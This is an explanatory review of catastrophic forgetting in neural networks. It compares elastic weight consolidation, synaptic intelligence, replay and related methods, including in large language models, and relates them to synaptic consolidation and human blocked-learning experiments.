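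The results are promising in much larger models than those in the earlier experiments. The team modified Llama 3 language models with roughly 3 billion and 8 billion weights and gave them further training on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models then sorted customer requests and encyclopaedia entries into categories introduced in stages. They were more accurate than EWC and more accurate than an unmodified Llama 3 that had the same further training and relied on examples in its prompt.

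In another test, the models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. When the ordinary model learned them one after the other, its performance fell almost to the level it had from its original training alone. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned each language separately. Models with fewer levels did worse, which is good evidence that the added levels helped.

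The benefit was smaller in general language tests. The team also designed a complete architecture called Hope, which combines the chain of blocks with a component that learns to modify itself. Removing the chain raised Hope's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.24 to 13.04 and lowered its average accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.3%. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity must lose some old information to make room for new.

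## Harder tests: unlabelled tasks, long task sequences and large language models

Many of the earlier tests gave the network help it might not have in practice. For example, when Zenke, Poole and Ganguli tested synaptic intelligence (SI) on split MNIST, each pair of digits had its own outputs, and DeepMind's Atari agent had separate parameters for each game. Weight penalties do much worse without such help. Protecting old weights can also make new tasks harder to learn as tasks accumulate, and in large language models, replay has so far reduced forgetting more reliably than weight penalties have.

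### Three settings

Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings for continual learning, which correspond to the three versions of split MNIST described earlier. In task-incremental learning, the tester specifies the task. Similarly, people learning several musical instruments always know which one they are playing.

In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told which task it is being tested on, but every task uses the same outputs, such as "first member" and "second member" of a pair of digits. Learning to drive in different weather is an everyday example. In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. For example, a child who learns about cats and dogs one day and cows and horses the next must also tell a cat from a cow.

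The table adds results for EWC, SI and two kinds of replay to the earlier figures for sequential and joint training. Experience replay stored 100 images of each digit, less than 2% of those available. Generative replay trained a second network to generate imitation images of old digits.

| Method | Task named | Task not named, shared outputs | Choice among all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
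| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| SI | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% |
| Experience replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

When the network was given the task's identity, every method was nearly as accurate as joint training. Van de Ven and colleagues also divided the same number of weights among five small networks, one for each pair, which made forgetting impossible. These networks averaged 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than EWC or SI. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten groups of categories, separate networks reached 76.8%, compared with 76.3% for EWC and 74.8% for SI. The penalties prevented most forgetting in a shared network, but sharing the network did not improve accuracy.

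With shared outputs and no task label, EWC gained only three percentage points over no protection, and SI gained seven. EWC did well on permuted MNIST, even though every permutation also uses the same ten outputs. One likely reason is that a digit keeps its label in every permutation, so the tasks can share the later layers. In split MNIST, the label "first member of the pair" covers five unrelated digits.

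When the network had to choose among all ten digits, EWC and SI were hardly better than no protection. The same was true on CIFAR-100, where EWC reached 8.2% accuracy, compared with 7.7% without protection and 49.8% with joint training. Experience replay reached 37.6%, but it stored 100 images per category, a fifth of the training data. Generative replay reached only 9.7%, and van de Ven and colleagues conclude that imitating raw images is a poor approach when the images are complex.

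### Classes that the network never compares

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail in class-incremental learning because they give the network no way to compare classes it never sees together. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the digits zero and one. For an image of a one, it scores "one" at 5, "zero" at 0 and "two" at −5, and it chooses the digit with the highest score.

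Training then moves to twos and threes. Every label is now "two" or "three", so the algorithm can lower the loss by raising those two scores for almost any image. If the score for "two" rises to 8 on an image of a one, the network gives the wrong answer, even though the score for "one" is still 5 higher than the score for "zero". The network can still tell zeros from ones, but it has never been trained to tell ones from twos.

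The importances do little to prevent this. After the first stage, the network assigns "two" almost no probability. For the weights leading to an output with probability p, the Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.001, compared with 0.25 when p is 0.5. EWC therefore barely penalises changes to these weights.

Replay solves the problem by putting ones and twos in the same training batch. Another solution is to compare the classes during testing. Van de Ven and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, then assigned each new image to the class whose model fitted it best. New classes could not overwrite old ones because each had its own model. This classifier reached 93.8% accuracy on split MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-100, where it came close to joint training.

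### Better importances and pre-trained networks

Poor estimates of importance also contribute to the failure. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting, without storing old images. They compared existing penalties, including Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), with a corrected version of EWC:

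| Method | 5 groups of 20 categories | 10 groups of 10 | 20 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.8% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| SI | 13.1% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| MAS | 29.5% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| Corrected EWC | 46.9% | 29.4% | 18.0% |

A network that recognised only the latest group perfectly would score 20%, 10% and 5%, so standard EWC preserved very little.

The correction addresses the flaw Wiest also identified, that examples the network classifies confidently add almost nothing to the importances. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every output score when calculating the importances. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the correct label's probability becomes 0.01 instead of 0.99. The squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.98, so the weights that produce a confident correct answer receive strong protection.

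Corrected EWC still lost more than 60% of its accuracy as the number of groups rose from five to 20. It did much better when the network started with many categories. In a test on 100 categories from the ImageNet photograph collection, the network learned 50 together and then the other 50 in ten groups of five. Standard EWC ended at 5.8% accuracy and the corrected version at 58.9%. Recognising only the first 50 categories, even perfectly, would give 50%, so the network must also have recognised some of the later ones. Penalties can therefore help in this setting, perhaps because features that separate 50 categories also help to separate new ones.

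Pre-training on a broad collection of data may help in the same way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, started from a pre-trained image network and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a matrix of original weights, W₀, and learns a small update to it:

W = W₀ + AB

A and B are narrow matrices, so they contain few numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a width of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On CIFAR-100, again in the class-incremental setting, LoRA alone reached 83.0%, and adding EWC raised this to 87.9%. Most of the improvement over networks trained from scratch thus came without EWC's penalty.

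Zheng and colleagues penalise changes in the product of A and B. If A and B were single numbers, changing them from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2 would leave their product at 6 and the network's behaviour unchanged, but separate penalties would discourage both changes. Penalising A and B separately reached only 86.4%.

### The cost of protection

Each protected task can make a weight harder to change. Suppose that n old tasks have left a weight at 0, each with a curvature of 1, and a new task with the same curvature would be best at 1. With λ = 1, training on the new task moves the weight to

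θ = 1/(n + 1)

The weight moves halfway after one old task, but only a hundredth of the way after 99. This is the best compromise if all 100 tasks depend on this weight. But EWC also restricts changes that other weights could have compensated for, so the network's capacity for new learning can run out sooner than the tasks require.

One remedy is to let old importance values fade. Online EWC does this, and it had higher final accuracy than standard EWC in every class-incremental test that Liu and Chang ran. Fading also helped in Bonnet and colleagues' test with 200 permuted tasks.

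More accurate importance values can reduce forgetting without making new tasks harder to learn. Liu and Chang trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in turn. With standard EWC, its accuracy on the first task, answering questions about photographs, fell from 67.9% to 18.7%. With the corrected importance values, it still fell by about half, from 67.7% to 33.6%. Both versions learned the last task equally well, reaching about 59%. Standard EWC forgot more because it had failed to protect the right weights.

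### Loss of plasticity

A network can become worse at learning new tasks even when nothing protects its weights. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call this problem loss of plasticity. Ordinary gradient descent can cause both this and the forgetting of old tasks.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a long sequence of tasks in which a network had to distinguish two ImageNet categories. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever the step size. The tasks had not become harder on average, so the network must have become less able to learn.

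In a second experiment, they added CIFAR-100 categories five at a time but kept training on all the old categories, to separate loss of plasticity from forgetting. At first, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

A network can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so training is never entirely stationary.

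Inside these networks, many units had become inactive or behaved much like one another, and the weights had often grown large. A penalty that pulls every weight towards zero reduced the problem in many cases. This differs from EWC, which pulls weights towards the values that suited old tasks. Dohare and colleagues had more success with continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a new one. It tracks each unit's usefulness, u, with a running average:

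u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum covers the weights leading out of it. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives the new one random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the new unit does not immediately affect the network's output. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation uses a measure of importance to find what the network can do without, whereas EWC uses one to find what it should keep. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where the network ended with 76.1% accuracy on all 100 categories. But the training still included the old images, so this result does not show that continual backpropagation could replace replay or EWC. A network that learns for a long time without old data would have to avoid both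 forgetting and loss of plasticity.

### Penalties in large language models

In pre-training, a large language model learns from a huge, general collection of text. Developers can then continue this training on new text or fine-tune the model on examples of a particular task. Either can make the model forget some of what it learned before.

Standard EWC needs a lot of memory at this scale because it stores the old weights and an importance value for every weight, as well as the current weights. Zheng and colleagues put the total at three times the memory of the original model. This is a serious problem for models with several billion weights, though full EWC is practical to test on smaller ones.

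Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all 2 billion weights of a Gemma2 model on Lithuanian web text. They calculated each weight's importance from MMLU, a collection of English exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They then tested the model on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, in English and Lithuanian.

Without a penalty, average accuracy fell substantially. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. The web text contained little mathematics, and the unprotected model became worse at school-level problems. A penalty strength λ above 10⁶ preserved this ability, but above about 10¹¹ the model hardly changed, so it stopped learning. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than the others because the same benchmark supplied the importances. Šliogeris and colleagues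 compared EWC only with no protection, so their experiment does not show whether replay would have done better.

*GAIN* (2026) reports the trade-off between old and new learning more precisely. It describes experiments in which GPT-2 Large, an older language model, learned text from several domains in turn through LoRA. The table gives the change in a measure of error, so negative numbers are improvements:

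| Training | New domains | Earlier material |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| With EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| With EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| With EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

The weakest penalty removed almost three-quarters of the forgetting and hardly reduced new learning. The strongest improved performance on earlier material, but made the gain on new domains about 40% smaller.

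These two studies had encouraging results, but Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that EWC only delayed the loss of facts. They generated biographies of 120,000 imaginary people, each with a birthplace, an employer and three other attributes. They trained small language models on the biographies of five-sixths of these people first, then on the rest. A stronger penalty slowed forgetting, but by the end the models had lost as much old knowledge as they would have without EWC. A very strong penalty could even make matters worse.

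Wang and colleagues explain the result by mathematically analysing a simplified one-layer model. The penalty changed where training ended in the earlier two-weight example, but in their analysis the model retains its knowledge about a word only if every weight storing that knowledge has substantial importance. They argue that this condition is unrealistic when a model stores many facts. Weights with almost no importance can still drift towards values that suit the new facts, and the model gradually loses the old facts.

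The results may differ from those of the Lithuanian experiment because the researchers measured different things. A model must retain a specific fact to recall an arbitrary employer, but it may still do well on a multiple-choice test of general ability after losing many details. The amount of training also matters, because a penalty that only slows forgetting can appear to prevent it if training stops early.

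Replay also did better than EWC in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (October 2026), where EWC reduced forgetting only by severely impairing new learning. The paper's method uses Fisher information to choose which new texts to train on, instead of penalising changes to weights. It more than halved forgetting relative to the next-best method, although replay was slightly better on one test of general language.

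The penalty strengths in these studies are hard to compare. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses EWC as a baseline with λ = 0.5, while Šliogeris and colleagues tried values up to 10¹². Van de Ven's comparison showed that such values mean little without the details of the Fisher calculation.

### Replay from the model's own memory

Language models can generate their own replay material, which helps when the original training text is unavailable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition (addition with remainders) on three-digit inputs, one task after another. Ordinary training erased the model's ability to do the earlier tasks, but training that also included examples it had generated itself preserved that ability completely.

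The quality of this material matters when there is much more to remember. Wang and colleagues prompted the original model with fragments of the new biographies and mixed its responses into the new training data, so that half of the mixture was replay. When they selected the fragments that received most of the model's attention, a model with 160 million weights could still reproduce 29.8% of the old facts exactly. It reproduced 3.1% with random fragments and 6.0% with LAMOL, an earlier method of generating replay. All three versions learned the new facts well.

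Replay reduced forgetting here but did not prevent it. Stored text is more dependable because it doesn't rely on what the model can already recall. Wang and colleagues also found that text about many people worked better than the same amount of text about fewer people. The model retained a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge even when old material made up only a tenth of the training mixture.

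### Keeping changes small or local

The way a model learns a new task can reduce forgetting without replay or an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generated its own answers and received a reward for correct ones. When the two versions performed equally well on the new task, the one trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, as measured by six unrelated benchmarks.

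Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 60% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning only removes the wrong answers, the two styles rise to about 86% and 14%. Supervised training on examples that use only the second style would push the first from 60% towards zero. Both methods make the model accurate, but supervised training changes its behaviour far more.

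Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to possible answers. They calculated it on the new task, so they did not need the old data. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes, scaled by Fisher information as in EWC, accounted for 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

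In the digit experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible, so the advantage is not specific to reinforcement learning. The result also helps to explain the limits of weight penalties. For very small weight changes on the same inputs, the full Fisher information matrix gives a close approximation to the KL divergence. EWC uses only the diagonal of that matrix, and fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond the range where the approximation holds. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

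Another approach is to change very few weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a small number for each token. When new information arrives, training changes only slots that the model uses heavily for that information but rarely for general text. The score for slot i is

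(share of current use) × log[(B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1)]

where B is the number of batches of general text in a reference sample and bᵢ is the number in which the model used the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that appears in all of them gets a score of zero, however much the new information uses it. For a slot that appears in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method therefore avoids slots with general functions, and it needs no task boundaries.

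Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested its knowledge with a separate set of questions. Their method, sparse updates, changed 500 slots in the model's memory layer at each step. Performance on the separate questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, although the model learned at least as many new facts with sparse updates as with the other two methods. Updating every slot the model used caused more forgetting, so a memory layer alone was not enough. The method requires a model with such a layer, and the comparison did not include EWC or replay.

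### How deployed models acquire new knowledge

In 2025, Lin and colleagues described language models as mostly static after deployment, as did Shenfeld and colleagues. New knowledge enters the weights through further training rather than through everyday use. In 2026, Wang and colleagues called replay the standard approach to continual pre-training and said that weight penalties had limited effectiveness in practice.

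Replay is easiest for the company that trained the model, because outsiders seldom have the original training text. It is not simple even for the company, since Lin and colleagues point out that a modern model is trained in several stages, and an update has to preserve both its general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions that it learned later.

Research from October 2026 uses EWC mainly for comparison, while newer methods try to limit interference in other ways. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, restricts training to selected weights instead of penalising changes across the whole network. These papers suggest that by late 2026 EWC was not the usual way to add knowledge to a language model. However, they are not companies' accounts of how they train their leading models, and some companies may use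 weight penalties.

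## How closely the algorithms resemble the brain

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) resembles the neocortex less than its name suggests. It lets important weights change and then pulls them back toward their old values, whereas consolidated synapses are thought to become harder to change. It also relies on a calculation that real synapses probably cannot perform. Synaptic intelligence (SI) and the cascade model are closer to the biology in some respects. Experiments on people complicate the comparison, because people sometimes forget in much the same way as networks.

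### Comparing the mechanisms

| | Neocortex | EWC | SI | Cascade model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Possibly a minority of spines | Every weight, in proportion to its importance | Every weight, in proportion to its importance | Synapses with a history of repeated changes in one direction |
| How | Possibly lower readiness to change, along with separate branches for separate tasks | A pull back to the old value | A pull back to the old value | A lower chance of changing |
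| Where importance comes from | Unknown; perhaps chemistry inside the synapse | A separate pass over the old task's data | A running total for each weight | No measure of importance |
| When | Over minutes to days, with no known signal that a task has ended | At the task boundary | Throughout training, but the penalty changes only at the boundary | At every plasticity event |
| What else helps | Sparse activity, new synapses, sleep and replay | Nothing built in | Nothing built in | Nothing built in |

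Yang and colleagues estimate that very few new spines last for an animal's whole life, whereas EWC gives every weight some protection, though often very little. Accounts of the biology sometimes overstate how much the brain protects. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), for example, write in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that many new spines last for life, "as if they were being protected from further change".

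Weights and spines also change in different ways. Etter points out that a biological neuron releases either excitatory or inhibitory chemicals, a rule that artificial networks typically ignore. A weight can therefore pass through zero and change sign, and EWC can later pull it back toward its old value. When a spine disappears, there is no connection left to restore, though the neuron may grow a new one. Mice formed many new spines within two days of rotarod training, but the networks in the EWC experiments had a fixed set of connections.

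The most important difference is that a synapse that had become less ready to change would resist from the first update, while the EWC penalty has no effect until a weight has moved. Every weight starts a new task at its old value, where the penalty exerts no pull, so the first update moves an important weight as far as an unimportant one with the same loss gradient.

Suppose that the new task pushes a weight with a constant slope of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The table compares an ordinary weight with one that learns at a fifth of the normal rate and one with an EWC penalty of λF = 5:

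| Updates | Distance moved by ordinary weight | By weight with a fifth of the learning rate | By weight with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Making a connection less plastic slows the loss of its old value, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits how far the value moves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe both the brain and their algorithm as making important connections less plastic, but for EWC this describes only where the weights end up, not how they change. The Bayesian method MESU is closer to the biological idea because it gives well-established weights smaller updates.

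Another difference is what calculates importance. Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to imagine how a real synapse could compute EWC's Fisher information. SI is more plausible because each weight keeps a record of its own contribution. When training follows the gradient, a weight's changes are proportional to its gradient, so a synapse could estimate its contribution by adding up the squares of its changes. It would need some internal variable besides its strength to do this.

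SI's record is local to each weight only once the gradient has reached that weight. Networks calculate gradients by backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the layers using the same weights as the forward signals. Etter notes that synapses generally carry signals in one direction and that biological evidence does not support an exact match between forward and backward weights. Some other process would have to supply each synapse with information about how its change affected the animal's performance.

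Pagkalos and colleagues suggest that dendrites could help neurons implement something like EWC or SI. They cite three modelling studies, published between 2016 and 2020, in which related synapses cluster on a dendrite and plasticity that depends on NMDA receptors stabilises the memory. But clustering depends on which synapses are active together, and this need not match how much changing one of them would impair a skill.

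EWC and SI also depend on task boundaries, unlike the cascade model and probably the brain. Everyday experience seldom has such clear boundaries. Zenke and Laborieux give the example of driving through mountains that gradually turn into desert.

### Other processes in the brain

EWC and SI leave out several processes that could reduce the need to protect synapses, such as using different neurons for different tasks. Flesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which macaques sorted pictures of animals according to two unrelated schemes. In the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in controlling behaviour, 29% of neurons were active under only one scheme and 2% under both. Driscoll and colleagues, by contrast, found that new patterns in a maze task tended to recruit neurons that had recently responded to the old ones. The brain may separate tasks more when they require conflicting responses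 than when one extends another.

*Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy, 2024) lists further candidates. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin act on many neurons at once and can alter how readily their synapses change. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also affect metaplasticity, and cycles of sleep and waking may help organise memory storage.

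The growth of new neurons resembles methods that enlarge an artificial network for each task, but it is a weaker candidate for how the brain prevents forgetting. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* notes that new neurons seem to form in only a few brain areas and in small numbers. Researchers also disagree about whether they form in adult humans.

Many mechanisms may help the brain retain skills, so a mouse's success at keeping two skills is little evidence for any one mechanism. In a network, an experimenter can remove the penalty and leave everything else unchanged. The closest biological equivalent would be to block synaptic stabilisation without affecting sleep, replay or the separation of tasks, and none of the experiments on spines has done this.

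### Learning in blocks

The comparison with the brain assumes that people learn tasks in sequence without catastrophic forgetting. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same pair of tasks. About 200 adults played a game in which they decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. Leafiness determined whether a tree would grow in one garden and branchiness in the other, which players had to learn from the points they won or lost.

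Each person had 200 training trials per garden. One group completed all the trials for one garden before moving to the other, while another group switched between gardens at random. A third group switched every 20 trials, and a fourth switched every two. Everyone then took the same test, with 200 new trials that mixed the gardens and gave no feedback.

People who trained in two long blocks did better on the mixed test than those who trained on mixed trials, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although they had experienced only one change during training. Those who trained on mixed trials were more likely to combine the two rules into a single diagonal boundary for both gardens, for example by planting any tree that was leafy and branchy enough overall. If both features vary evenly and independently, a rule that weighs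 them equally would be right about 75% of the time in either garden.

Standard image networks showed the opposite pattern. They quickly reached top performance in both gardens with mixed training, but with blocked training their accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance after each switch.

The people had an advantage because they had spent their lives looking at objects before they saw these trees. In a second experiment, those who already tended to arrange the trees by leafiness and branchiness benefited most from training in blocks. Flesch and colleagues gave networks similar prior knowledge by first training another network to compress each tree picture into two numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. Networks that used this compressed description still forgot, but less than before. So part of the gap between people and networks comes from what each had learned beforehand.

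The benefit of blocks also depends on the rules. When the correct boundaries ran diagonally, so that players had to combine leafiness and branchiness, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Players trained in blocks still learned more accurate boundaries but made more random errors. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* cites research in which blocks helped people learn categories with a simple rule (d = 0.47), while mixed training helped when no simple rule was available (d = 0.33).

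Training in blocks can help with quite different material. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. The order of events depended on which of two cafés the story was set in, but nobody told the readers this.

The gardening results are weak evidence for synaptic consolidation. The game had only 600 trials, so it probably ended before sleep or any slow stabilisation of spines could have much effect. A faster mechanism must have kept the two rules separate.

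### A model that learns to separate the tasks

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reproduced the human pattern with a network that has no penalty on its weights. They first examined why a standard network fails. Its input included a cue that identified the task, but the cue never changed during a long block, so the network could solve each task without using it. By the end, it applied the second rule to both tasks. With mixed training, the network had to use the cue, and 20% of its hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature in only one task.

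They then added two features to the network. After each ordinary update, a step based on Hebb's rule strengthened the connections from the cue to hidden units that carried information relevant to the current task. The cue therefore came to switch one set of units on and another off. This is context-dependent gating, but the network learned the gates rather than the experimenters choosing them.

The other feature made the cue "sluggish", so that it carried over from earlier trials:

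signal now = (1 − α) × present cue + α × previous signal

If α is 0.5, half the signal on the first trial after a switch is left over from the other task. In a long block, the leftover part falls below 0.1% after ten trials. When tasks come in random order, a quarter of the signal comes from the wrong task on average. The two tasks then interfere with each other, as they did in people.

The model makes separation a good explanation for the result, though the researchers designed it after seeing the human data. Brain scans also fit this explanation. Flesch and colleagues report that, in people who had trained in blocks, activity patterns in parietal and prefrontal areas represented the two relevant features along independent directions. The scans measured changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons, so they cannot show whether any synapses had become harder to change.

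### When people forget like networks

Holton and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, challenge the premise more directly. They gave people and networks task A, then task B, then A again. When B resembled A, both learned B more easily because they could reuse what they already knew, but they did worse on A afterwards.

When the networks adapted existing representations for task B, they learned it faster but overwrote part of what task A required. People differed in how much they reused what they had already learned. Those the researchers call "lumpers" transferred more knowledge to B and suffered more interference, while "splitters" avoided the interference but gained less from their earlier learning.

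Networks could behave like either group, depending on how they learned. They behaved like lumpers in the "rich" regime, which usually begins with small random weights and where a network reshapes its hidden layers to suit the task. They behaved like splitters in the "lazy" regime, which begins with larger weights and where the hidden layers change little and most learning takes place in the output weights.

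This is consistent with the gardening experiment. Blocked practice can be better than mixed practice and still cause some interference, and the two gardens depended on unrelated features. Together, the results suggest that people avoid severe forgetting in many situations, but not all. French's rats provide similar evidence, since they seemed to forget one time interval after learning another.

The results also change what a good algorithm should aim for. If interference partly results from reusing knowledge, an algorithm that prevents all of it may learn related tasks more slowly. A method modelled on human learning would allow some overlap between similar tasks and keep conflicting ones separate. EWC can share weights between tasks, but its penalty does not depend on how similar the new task is to the old one.

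### Different views of what the brain needs

Zenke and Laborieux argue that synapses need internal states that change over several time scales, and that plasticity must depend on these states to determine which connections can safely change. They base this on models of tagging experiments and calculations of memory lifetime, both of which require hidden variables. They think the brain probably uses metaplasticity in a similar way to EWC and SI, but acknowledge that many details are unknown.

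According to complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the brain protects old memories mainly through replay. The fast-learning hippocampus reactivates old experiences so that the slower neocortex learns them alongside new ones. Replay could work even if no individual synapse in the neocortex resisted change.

The benefit of blocked practice is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this theory, under which mixing the tasks from the start should make learning easier. However, replay could still mix the tasks internally after blocked practice. Flesch and colleagues consider synaptic protection and replay two promising explanations, and add the early separation of tasks as a third.

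Replay and synaptic consolidation may also depend on each other. Zenke and Laborieux describe a 2022 model by Tomé, Sadeh and Clopath with several connected brain regions. In this model, repeated reactivation could produce systems consolidation only if consolidation within the synapses had suitable time scales. Replay may determine which patterns the neocortex reactivates, while processes within the synapses determine how long each synaptic change lasts.

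*Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* cites a 2022 review by Kudithipudi and colleagues, *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, for the idea that the brain probably uses several mechanisms at once, some of them only loosely related to the methods used in machines. The success of gating combined with SI supports using several mechanisms in artificial networks too. But a long list of mechanisms is hard to test unless researchers specify what each one contributes and what should happen when it is missing.

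One can also treat the biology purely as a source of ideas. Flesch and colleagues say that some machine-learning methods draw "loose inspiration" from neuroscience, and they relate weight penalties to synaptic plasticity on different time scales. EWC's derivation starts from Bayes' rule and uses no facts about dendritic spines, so Huszár could correct the penalty for three or more tasks without discussing the brain. EWC's score on permuted digits also does not depend on whether spines store skills.

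### What a network's success can show

If a network succeeds at a task, its mechanism is sufficient for that task under the conditions tested. Synaptic intelligence (SI), for instance, can greatly reduce forgetting by estimating each weight's importance from that weight's own history. This makes a similar process in the brain more plausible, but does not show that it exists.

We cannot tell which method the brain uses from performance alone, because different methods often perform equally well. On permuted digits, for example, SI and the hidden-number rule for two-valued weights each did about as well as EWC. The human results in the gardening game are more informative because people learned poorly from mixed trials, a weakness that a standard network does not share.

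Failures of brain-inspired algorithms are also informative, though their cause may be unclear. Etter argues that when a feature of the brain does not work in an artificial network, it is often because researchers do not understand the feature well enough. The cascade model's limited success in deep networks could mean that the model is a poor theory of the brain, or that gradient descent produces changes unlike those in real synapses.

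### Predictions for dendritic spines

Zenke and Laborieux call for predictions that experimenters can check at several levels, from single synapses to whole networks. For dendritic spines, the equations for EWC and SI suggest one main prediction, that a spine's resistance to change should match its importance to an old skill. Experimenters could measure how well spines of the same size withstand stimulation that normally weakens them, then shrink the most resistant spines in some mice and an equal number of the least resistant in others. If the neocortex works like EWC, the first group should lose more of the skill. This experiment would require a way to select spines by their resistance, which AS-PaRac1 cannot do because it labels recently potentiated spines.

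EWC also predicts that a displaced spine should return to its earlier size, whether it has grown or shrunk. With λη = 0.01, a weight with an importance of 10 closes 10% of the remaining gap at each update if nothing else pushes it, so about 35% of the displacement remains after ten updates. With an importance of 0.1, about 99% remains. Spines tend to drift back towards an average size, so the best test would be to shrink an unusually large spine, because a return to its old size would take it away from the average. In a beaker chain, the strength can also recover, but the rate does not depend on importance.

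SI makes the stranger prediction that a spine that grows unsteadily should be more strongly protected than one that grows steadily by the same amount. Suppose that one spine grows by 0.1 units on each of ten days, while another alternates daily between growing by 0.4 and shrinking by 0.2. Both end up 1 unit larger. SI divides the sum of the squared changes by the square of the total change, which gives 0.1 for the steady spine and 1 for the unsteady one, so the unsteady spine should be ten times as strongly protected. The cascade model predicts roughly the opposite, because repeated changes in one direction move a synapse to more resistant states and reversals reset it.

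Daily imaging could track both kinds of growth, but the test would have to allow for changes unrelated to learning. An estimate of a synapse's importance that included every random fluctuation would be too high, just as noise from small batches inflates SI's estimates. A failed prediction would therefore be evidence against this way of estimating importance, but not against every form of synaptic protection.

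Researchers could also test when resistance develops by measuring it in separate groups of mice after each training session and again several days after the last one. A rise within sessions would support a continuous process like the one in the cascade model. If resistance rose only overnight, and depriving the mice of sleep prevented the rise, sleep might serve as a task boundary.
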